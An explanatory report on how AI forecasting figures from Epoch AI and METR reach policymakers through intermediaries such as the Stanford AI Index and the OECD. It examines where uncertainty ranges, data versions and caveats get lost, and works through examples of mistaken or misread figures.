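# How AI forecasting data reaches policymakers through intermediaries

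## What forecasting groups publish and who passes it on

In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit, published a chart in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. Within little more than a year, the chart had helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from US senator Bernie Sanders, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

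A figure of this kind can also reach an official through a longer chain of organisations. The chain starts with a *forecasting group*, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress and projects the data forward. METR and Epoch AI, a non-profit institute founded in 2021, are both forecasting groups. An index or an intergovernmental body then includes the figure in its own report. Examples are the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, and the OECD, which gathers data and policy advice for its mostly wealthy member countries. A think tank then bases an argument or a projection on this material. A briefing service, such as a parliament's research staff, condenses all this into a few pages for the official to read. Every organisation between the forecasting group and the official is an *intermediary*, and each transfer of a figure from one publication to another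 is a *relay*.

Figures don't always pass through every intermediary before reaching policymakers. Epoch AI lists both the Stanford AI Index and the UK government among the bodies that cite its research, so its numbers can reach a government office with or without passing through an index. Forecasting groups also relay each other's work. Epoch AI republishes METR's measurements, with a short summary of METR's method, on the *METR Time Horizons* page of its benchmark collection. A reader who gets the numbers there is already getting them second-hand.

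### Why officials use intermediaries

The most obvious reason policymakers rely on intermediaries is lack of time. In a literature review on the evidence decision-makers want, CSSP (2019), a US centre for social policy, found that policymakers prefer summaries of one or two pages without academic jargon. Epoch AI's documentation, which includes a table of operation counts for every type of neural network layer, is clearly written for different readers.

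CSSP found that evidence reaches policymakers through people they know: colleagues, staff, academics they trust, and representatives of think tanks and interest groups, who explain what the evidence means and what to do about it. Policymakers also struggle to find credible, unbiased information, and an intermediary with institutional standing solves that problem, or seems to. An official who cites the OECD in a memo does not have to defend the methods of a small non-profit unknown to the minister, and a parliamentary research service that works for all parties has a reputation for neutrality to protect. But CSSP's list also includes interest groups, so an intermediary that policymakers trust may well favor one side.

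There is some evidence that research reaches policymakers through layers of intermediaries. The publisher Springer Nature reports in *Making research policy-ready* that, among policy bodies, think tanks, NGOs and international organisations cite academic papers most often, and that other policymakers then frequently cite these organisations' studies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) also places intermediaries such as think tanks and policy labs between the producers and users of evidence in its framework of how evidence informs policy. Both works cover research in general, mostly on social policy and development, so they apply to AI forecasts only by analogy. Policymakers probably rely on intermediaries more for AI, because the figures change month by month and few civil servants could check them.

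### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI models, which it describes as the largest of its kind. On 24 November 2026 the database held over 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Anyone can download it as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. In its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI promises to update the file daily and permits free reuse under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which requires users to credit the source. The citation it recommends includes the date of access, which readers need to tell which day's file an intermediary used.

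Each row of the file describes one model, including its developer, the developer's country, its release date, its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) and the hardware used to train it. The column that policy reports rely on most is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many cells are empty. Of the 3,731 models in the field guide, Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute and only 225 have one for training cost. Any claim about the growth of compute across "AI models" therefore covers a minority of the models on file, and which models those are depends on what developers disclose.

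Epoch AI also marks 1,128 of the models as *notable*. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* required a model to have more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above one million dollars (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher), more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or historical significance. Staff can also add models that seem equally important, so a count of notable models by country depends partly on their judgement.

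These definitions vary slightly between Epoch AI's pages. On a version of the database's front page from when it held over 3,500 models, Epoch AI set the citation threshold at 1,000. It also defined a *frontier* model there as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute at its release, but the field guide limits the term to the top five. So readers can't tell which models an intermediary means if it writes only "frontier models, as defined by Epoch AI".

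### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Where a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI copies the number. Where the developer does not, its staff estimate it, by methods they set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One method works from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{training time} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Multiplying the chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and a utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI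 assumed the utilisation and the number format, which determines the peak speed, because OpenAI published neither.

The other main method counts operations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct itself afterwards. Hence the rule of thumb:

$$\text{compute} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens} \times \text{passes through the data}$$

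Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the information, because the method doesn't require a guess about utilisation. The field guide shows both calculations for Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 1,720,320 hours of chip time and an assumed utilisation of 0.40. The two results differ by about 9%, which is reassuring, though Epoch AI chose this model as one of the best-documented recent ones.

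For some models, there is too little information to use either method, so Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. It then checks how much the estimate changes when some benchmarks are left out, and considers what it knows about the developer's stock of chips. Because these estimates assume a link between compute and performance, an intermediary who plotted them against benchmark scores would find a tight relationship created by Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude them from studies of that link, and a column in the file lets researchers filter by method.

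Epoch AI labels each record Confident, Likely or Speculative to show how far off its estimate might be. Each label stands for a 90% *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate that should contain the true value about nine times in ten. For a Confident estimate of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, the interval runs from 3 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²².

| Label | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
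|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time known, utilisation assumed |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | MedBERT, a medical model: hardware and time known, number format not |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4: second-hand reports of hardware and duration |

A Speculative estimate thus spans a factor of nearly a thousand. The table uses 10²⁵ FLOP because models of that scale face additional requirements under the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI counted over 30 models that it believed were above this threshold in the September 2025 version of its *Data on AI Models* (2025). If a model's best estimate is exactly 10²⁵ FLOP but is rated Speculative, its actual compute could be far below or far above the threshold.

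The label is in a separate column of the file from the compute value, and Epoch AI marks Speculative points on its graphs with a small question mark. These warnings are easily lost when someone copies only the compute column or redraws the graph in a house style. Even careful readers can misread the label. It describes the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and training dataset size), so a Speculative record may contain a well-known parameter count.

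Epoch AI also attaches intervals to some of its trend figures. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In September 2025, its headline figure for notable models since 2010 was a factor of 4.4 per year. The two figures are compatible because they cover different sets of models over different periods, but a briefing that quotes "Epoch AI's growth rate" could mean either.

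In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* had only three entries. In June 2024 the group redefined the confidence labels as 90% intervals, in May 2025 it rearranged columns and clarified several fields, and in July 2025 it extended the documentation from notable models to all models. No entry concerns the value for a particular model. An earlier manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, listed a "Last modified" date for every row, but the current field guide does not. An outsider may well need last year's file to find out whether a given model's compute figure has changed since then.

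### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI's database mainly tracks the inputs used to build models, while METR measures what models can do. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, at eight hours, is making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR timed skilled professionals doing the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's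 length. For 21 tasks it had no such times and relied on researchers' estimates. The share of estimated lengths has since grown. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates in the 228-task suite that METR (2026) adopted when it re-estimated its figures.

AI models then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model METR fits a curve that links the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

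$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half when $t = h$. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the observed successes and failures, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model with an $h$ of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. In the original data the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so an intermediary that leaves out the words "half the time" may give readers a number several times too high for any job that needs reliability.

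Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR computes its intervals with a method called a hierarchical bootstrap. A program randomly samples from the existing task families, allowing repeats, so some families may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for the trend and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval indicates how much the result might have differed if METR had built another batch of similar tasks.

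METR's time-horizon estimates are very uncertain for the strongest models. Its December 2025 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite has few tasks long enough to make such a model fail, so a handful of results determines the estimate. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the central estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

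The trend is more reliable than the individual points. If the sample happens to contain hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out lower, but the slope of the line hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. Press and policy readers probably remember the horizons, which are given in hours, better than the doubling time.

METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, which the calculation treats as exact. In a research note, METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the newest models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,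 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation and found that the horizons' intervals widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Separately, Nguyen and Fithian point out that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

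METR has tried to make clear that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person used for comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an experienced colleague would. A horizon also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The chart also omits some models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

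METR has since moved beyond this suite. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An intermediary could easily report that result in a sentence but couldn't plot it on a chart of hours.

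### Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A third kind of source is the expert survey or forecasting panel. Its organisers ask specialists or experienced forecasters a question about the future, collect dates or probabilities, and publish the median with some measure of the spread. The provenance of such a figure is the wording of the question, the choice of respondents and the date they answered, since there is no dataset to download and check.

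On 14 January 2026, Cotra made an individual forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile 15 hours and the 80th percentile 40 hours. The range from 15 to 40 hours expresses Cotra's belief that the answer had a 60% chance of falling inside it, and was not calculated by bootstrapping. Seven weeks later, which is less time than many official reports spend in editing, the result for Opus 4.6 was out and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative, as of 5 March.

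### Versions, copies and recalculated numbers

A figure's *provenance* is the record of who produced it, by what method, and from which version of the data. An attribution such as "Llama 2 70B, 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI, by operation counting, file of 24 November 2026" includes the provenance, while "experts estimate" leaves it out.

A *snapshot* is a copy of a changing dataset taken on a stated date. The data-sharing site DataHub (2026) offers a snapshot of Epoch AI's database dated 19 March 2026. DataHub says it has about 21,000 entries, but Epoch AI counted only 3,545 models three months later. The larger figure may be a count of lines in the file, where the notes on a single model can run over several lines. A report that used DataHub's figure as the number of models would be wrong by a factor of six, while citing a source that seems reliable.

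*Data vintage* means the state of a dataset at a given time, before later corrections and additions. When Epoch AI opened its data hub for policymakers, journalists and others in 2024, the hub covered just over 800 notable models; the late-2026 field guide has 1,128. Some of the additions are new releases, and others are older models that the curators found or reclassified later. Two charts of 2022 can therefore differ even if both authors copied the data correctly.

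Vintages differ partly because of *reporting lag*, the delay before a dataset includes everything that happened in a period, which makes the latest period look too small. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but less prominent ones may take months. If a think tank counts a quarter's models as soon as the quarter ends, it will probably find a slowdown that disappears over the next few months as the missing models are added.

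Intermediaries also calculate *derived figures*, which are numbers based on a source's data but not published by the source. For example, a think tank might use Epoch AI's data to rank countries by notable models per capita. The ranking would be the think tank's own work, as would any mistakes in it.

On the day METR's November update appeared, MIT Technology Review reported on it, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised that report. The summary names both MIT Technology Review and METR. But it gives the doubling time on METR's "original plot" as four months, with no uncertainty interval, while the March 2025 paper gave about seven. Readers can't tell from the summary why the figures differ, though neither outlet necessarily made a mistake. METR kept adding models to the chart until May 2026, growth may have sped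 up after 2024, and "original" may mean the chart as it stood before the update.

The same three questions apply at every later stage of the chain: can the reader find a figure's source, tell which version of the figure the intermediary used, and see how much uncertainty the source reported?

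## How the Stanford AI Index turns source data into an annual report

The Stanford AI Index is a report of several hundred pages on AI research, performance, investment, education and policy. It began in 2017 as an offshoot of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes it each spring. A small staff compiles it under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. Earlier editions list Google and OpenAI, whose models the Index also compares, among its financial supporters. The 2024 edition reported that senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had cited previous editions.

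The AI Index staff get much of their data from outside partners. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses figures on models, chips and computing capacity from Epoch AI, on data centres from the listing company Cloudscene, on publications from the bibliographic database OpenAlex, and on electricity from the International Energy Agency. This breadth is probably the main attraction for officials, but the data get old between editions. The staff copied Epoch AI's model database in February 2026, and readers will keep citing this edition until the next one appears in 2027.

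### From Epoch AI's file to the chapter highlights

Stanford HAI starts with a snapshot of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026. It gives the date in a footnote and explains that yearly counts may differ from the previous edition's because Epoch AI keeps adding new and old models. Anyone who saved Epoch AI's file that day can repeat the counts. The chapter gives no snapshot date for its chip data.

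The staff then narrowed the database to notable models, of which 95 date from 2025, and sorted them by country, sector, developer and terms of release. They assigned countries using the author affiliations in the paper that introduced each model, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Stanford HAI says in the opening paragraph that Epoch AI's curators pick these models by hand and that the dataset is not a census of all AI models.

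Next the staff redrew the data in the Index's house style. A line under each chart names both the supplier of the data and the maker of the chart, a practice that many think tanks could copy. The Index also changed the unit for training compute from FLOP, which Epoch AI uses, to petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP). To find the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the Index's chart, readers therefore have to know that it equals 10 billion petaFLOP. A footnote describes Epoch AI's methods for estimating compute and links to the documentation, but it omits the size of the possible error. According to Epoch AI's own labels, the estimates may be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 31.

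The body text adds interpretation, often with a caveat. For example, Stanford HAI writes that US models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because US developers have not reported their compute. The research chapter opens with ten highlights of two or three sentences each, and the whole report opens with a list of top takeaways. A busy reader may see only the highlights and takeaways. The table compares the caveats in the body of the research chapter with the wording of its highlights.

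| Figure | Caveat in the body text or footnotes | Wording in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Global computing capacity | An estimate inferred from revenue and analyst reports; data start later for some chip makers | 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3 times a year; no caveat |
| Power capacity of AI data centres | Rated power of the chips sold, multiplied by about 2.5 | 29.6 GW; no caveat |
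| Number of data centres | Counts ignore size, computing capacity and use | 5,427 in the US, more than ten times any other country; no caveat |
| Number of parameters | Leading developers no longer disclose it | Near 1 trillion for three years; same caveat in the same highlight |
| Emissions from training Grok 4 | Depend on hardware, duration and energy source | 72,816 tons; keeps the word "estimated" |

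The highlight on parameters includes a caveat, so the format has room for one. The caveat is there because missing disclosure is part of the highlight's message. The editors seem to have cut caveats that only qualified a number.

### Computing capacity: 17.1 million H100-equivalents

The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each type into H100-equivalents:

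$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

A Google TPU v7 chip counts as about 2.3 units, and an H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, counts as 0.15. The unit compares chips by their specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for their performance in use.

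Chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing by estimated prices. Even for Nvidia, where the evidence is best, the revenue figures differ. Its chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. For Amazon, the researchers estimated that two data-centre campuses held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, judged this to be about half the total, and settled on 2.5 million.

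Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for most of its chip estimates, with the upper bound typically twice the lower. The Amazon rows have no interval, and the Huawei rows carry a note that their intervals shouldn't be taken too literally. The Index reduces these differences to a footnote, which says that the figures reflect "broader trends rather than exact counts" and that coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others. Stanford HAI usefully added the phrase about exact counts, while the rest of the footnote closely follows the caption under Epoch AI's chart.

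#### The growth rate

According to the highlights, capacity "grew 3.3x per year since 2022". The Index's own chart gives a different rate. The total is 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022, 1.57 million at the end of 2023 and 17.07 million at the end of 2025, so average annual growth from each starting point is

$$\left(\frac{17.07}{0.28}\right)^{1/3} \approx 3.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{17.07}{1.57}\right)^{1/2} \approx 3.3.$$

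The 3.3 figure matches growth measured from 2023 only by coincidence, so the match is not evidence that Stanford HAI measured from 2023 and wrote 2022 by mistake. Epoch AI got 3.3 by fitting a trend to the chips sold in each quarter, while the Index's chart shows the total sold so far.

A stock that someone starts counting from zero grows faster at first than the sales that feed it. Suppose sales grow steadily by a factor of 3.3 a year from the beginning of 2022. After $T$ years the stock is proportional to $3.3^T - 1$. Between the end of 2022 ($T=1$) and the end of 2025 ($T=4$) it grows by a factor of

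$$\frac{3.3^4-1}{3.3-1} \approx 51,$$

or about 3.7 a year. Most of the gap between 3.3 and 3.9 therefore comes from counting only chips sold since 2022. The shortcut was Epoch AI's before it was Stanford's: in the summary above its chart, Epoch AI also writes that "total available computing capacity" has grown by 3.3 times a year, and explains only further down that it fitted the rate to sales.

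Epoch AI also gives the 90% confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1, further down. Stanford HAI left it out of the highlights, the body text and the footnote. The range matters for planning because three years of growth at 2.7x a year multiplies sales by about 20, while growth at 4.1x a year multiplies them by about 69.

The chapter's overview gives a third version of the rate, in which the computing power "behind these models", meaning the notable models in the preceding sentences, has grown by about 3.3 times a year. But the figure covers every AI chip that five large designers sold, whatever the buyers used it for. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 10 to 15%. Some of the rest runs the systems that choose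 posts and advertisements on social media. An official who used the overview's figure for the growth of compute in frontier training would also underestimate it, since Epoch AI puts that growth at about 5 times a year.

#### The last quarter

The Index's chart shows the stock rising by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 and by only 0.5 million in the fourth. The drop reflects a reporting lag, not a collapse in AI chip sales. Epoch AI's table of 28 January 2026, which matches the Index's chart up to September, flags the fourth-quarter rows for Nvidia and Google as "Incomplete". Nvidia's latest published accounts ended on 26 October, and those of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, on 2 November. Stanford HAI plotted the quarter like any other and included its total in the highlights.

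Late accounts explain only part of the drop. Epoch AI's rows add up to 18.1 million for the end of 2025, a million more than the Index reports. The difference equals the chip maker AMD's total up to September. AMD has no row for the fourth quarter, and it looks as if charting software treated the missing row as zero, which removed every AMD chip sold since the start of 2024. The Index's chart of power capacity, drawn from the same rows, does not have this gap. It is unclear whether the error happened at Epoch AI or at Stanford, but nobody caught it before 17.1 million went into the highlights.

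Epoch AI's own figure for the end of 2025 rose within five months. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the launch of the chip database on 8 January, when the total was "more than 15 million". By 20 May, in the newsletter on frontier labs, Epoch AI put cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. The Index's number is about 15% lower. Using 20 million, growth since the end of 2023 is a factor of about 3.6 a year, which no longer appears to match the published 3.3.

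The newsletter also separates chips sold from chips in use, because data centres need time to install what they buy. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The Index calls its figure of 17.1 million "capacity", which suggests chips that are running. By that reading the figure is too high, although it is too low as a count of sales.

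The 2026 Index's growth rate is also dated. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023, when the first ChatGPT boom coincided with the arrival of the new H100. The Index's rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 averages that surge with the slower growth that followed. Over three years, sales would multiply by 16 at the newer rate and by 36 at the Index's rate, so a ministry that plans electricity supply from the Index would expect more than twice the increase implied by Epoch AI's newer figure.

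### Power capacity: 29.6 gigawatts

Stanford HAI explains the 29.6 GW power figure better than the compute figure. Epoch AI's data put the rated power of all the chips sold at 11.8 GW, which is multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The body text includes both the 11.8 GW and the multiplier, so a reader can redo the calculation.

The multiplier deserves more attention than the Index gives it. On its page about chip sales, Epoch AI writes that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would make the total 23.6 GW. A few pages later, the Index cites estimates by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao of 5.2 GW for the chips and 9.4 GW for complete systems at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's data for the same date give 5.4 GW for the chips and 13.5 GW in all. The chip figures are within 4% of each other, but the totals differ by over 40%, mostly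 because de Vries-Gao's multiplier is about 1.8 and Epoch AI's is 2.5. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since de Vries-Gao estimates demand and Epoch AI's series measures capacity. Stanford HAI doesn't point out the disagreement, but it keeps the error bars on de Vries-Gao's charts and explains what causes them.

The AI Index describes the 29.6 GW in its body text as "enough to power" all of New York State at peak demand, but the line for New York on the accompanying chart is at 31 GW. The shorter version in the highlights uses the more careful "comparable to", as Epoch AI did in the headline of its own analysis on 16 January.

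### A derived figure: emissions from training Grok 4

The figures so far came from Epoch AI, even where Stanford HAI rounded or reworded them. The Index also contains derived figures, such as the 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent for training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Under the chart, Stanford HAI correctly cites the AI Index as the source, along with a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues that seems to supply the everyday comparisons.

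An estimate of this kind multiplies several inputs:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{chip-hours} \times \text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

Overhead covers cooling and the rest of the facility, and carbon intensity is the CO₂ released per unit of electricity. Stanford HAI lists hardware efficiency, training time and the energy source as factors, and says its energy section draws on Epoch AI's data on individual models. The chapter does not give the values for Grok 4, and xAI did not publish them, so most must be estimates.

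In a rough calculation, the choice of assumptions more than doubles the estimated emissions from training Grok 4. If the training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all on H100s that can each perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, it would need about 350 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. At 700 watts per chip, that is 243 GWh. With no overhead and 0.3 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, emissions would be about 73,000 tons. This is close to the Index's figure, though the match doesn't show that its staff used these assumptions. With an overhead factor of 2 and 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, both ordinary assumptions, emissions would be 194,000 tons.

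The true training compute is also uncertain. Even if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 deserved the group's best label, Confident, it could be off by a factor of three either way, which would turn 72,816 tons into a range of 24,000 to 218,000. Stanford HAI writes "about 72,816 tons" in the body text, but the evidence supports only about one significant digit, so "roughly 70,000 tons" would be better, preferably with a range. The other digits come from the multiplication and make the estimate look like a measurement.

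The chart's comparison across models is more reliable, because the differences are so large. The Index lists training emissions of 0.01 tons for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and 5,184 tons for GPT-4. An error of a factor of three would not change the conclusion that emissions from the largest training runs have risen enormously, but it could easily change the order of Grok 4 and Grok 3 (59,200 tons).

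To help readers picture the figure, Stanford HAI notes that it exceeds an average car's lifetime emissions of 63 tons. It is more than 1,100 times as large.

### Sentences that misread their own charts

Stanford HAI introduces some errors into the Index after receiving the data intact. One chart shows the cumulative number of notable models trained on each type of chip since 2017. For the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, the line ends at 84. In the text above the chart, Stanford HAI writes that the number has increased, "with 84 models trained in 2025", but 84 is the total since 2017.

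The mistake can be seen from the chapter's own figures. It counts 95 notable models for 2025. If 84 of them had used the A100, few would be left for the 69 models that the next sentence assigns to the even older V100 or the 28 trained on the H100, since the three numbers add up to 181. Epoch AI's sales table also suggests a mistake, because it has no A100 sales after 2023.

This error matters for policy because the United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since 2022. An official who believed that nearly nine in ten of last year's important models were trained on that chip would greatly overestimate how useful older hardware is, and might decide which chips to control on that basis. The chart is correct and its title includes the word "cumulative", so a reader who checks it will find the error, but a briefing writer who copies the sentence will repeat the error and attribute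 it to both Stanford and Epoch AI.

The water figures have a similar problem. In the text, Stanford HAI puts the annual water use of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.3 to 1.6 kilolitres, about what a household uses in a few days, but the chart gives 1.3 to 1.6 *million* kilolitres. Unlike the A100 sentence, this one makes the missing word obvious, because it also compares the water use with the drinking water of 12 million people.

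### Benchmark scores without intervals

The chapter on technical performance in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relies heavily on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The highlights give March 2026 ratings, including 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating, but the Index's text omits it.

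On the usual chess scale, a model that leads by $d$ points should win a share of votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time, leaving ties aside. xAI and Google are one point apart, so a vote between their models is practically a coin toss. Stanford HAI's main message, that the leading companies have converged, holds up well without the margins, but the order within the group may not.

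The staff also turn the ratings into percentages. They report the lead of the best closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers, over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, as 3.3% in the highlights and 3.4% in the body. The lead is 49 points, which is 3.3% of the higher rating and 3.4% of the lower. Neither percentage means much, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all predicted votes unchanged but cut the lead to about 2%. By the formula, a 49-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of votes, which sounds like a bigger advantage than 3.3%. The same problem affects the 2.7% lead of US over Chinese models, which policymakers are likely to quote. That lead is 39 points, or about 56% of votes.

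The staff also put scores from different tests on one scale by dividing the best model's score on each benchmark by a human baseline, so that 100% means human level. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The near-100% figure is presumably a share of the human baseline, because the chapter's timeline gives scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025. The sentence doesn't mention the baseline, so someone who reads it alone could conclude that AI models could fix almost every bug in the test.

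The AI Index acknowledges these hazards in its discussion of benchmark quality. It cites audits that criticise widely used tests for not reporting statistical significance, and a review that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one test to 42% in another. It also reports research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. One of the report's highlights repeats both the 42% figure and the doubts about Arena. It appears three places below the highlight that ranks companies by their Arena ratings.

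The chapter's table of contents lists no section on METR's time horizons. The part on AI agents covers six other benchmarks, such as OSWorld, on which the success rate in ordinary computer tasks rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. These benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds, but they lack the link to human working time that made METR's chart so easy to project forward. An official who wants METR's measure will probably have to get it from another intermediary, which may or may not include the wide intervals.

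## How the OECD uses forecasting data in its platform and papers

OECD analysts report METR's time horizons and project them to 2030 in a working paper, which officials may not come across. A busy official would probably check the OECD.AI platform first, and that platform gets its data from other suppliers.

### The OECD.AI platform

OECD.AI is the OECD's website on AI policy. Its "Trends & data" section has regularly updated charts, mainly so that countries can compare themselves with each other. In November 2026, the OECD's list of sources for these charts included LinkedIn for jobs and skills, Preqin for investment, GitHub for software, Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis for models, and Oxford Innovation for computing power. It did not include Epoch AI or METR. METR's absence makes some sense because its time horizons describe models rather than countries. Epoch AI's absence is harder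 to explain, since its database records each developer's country.

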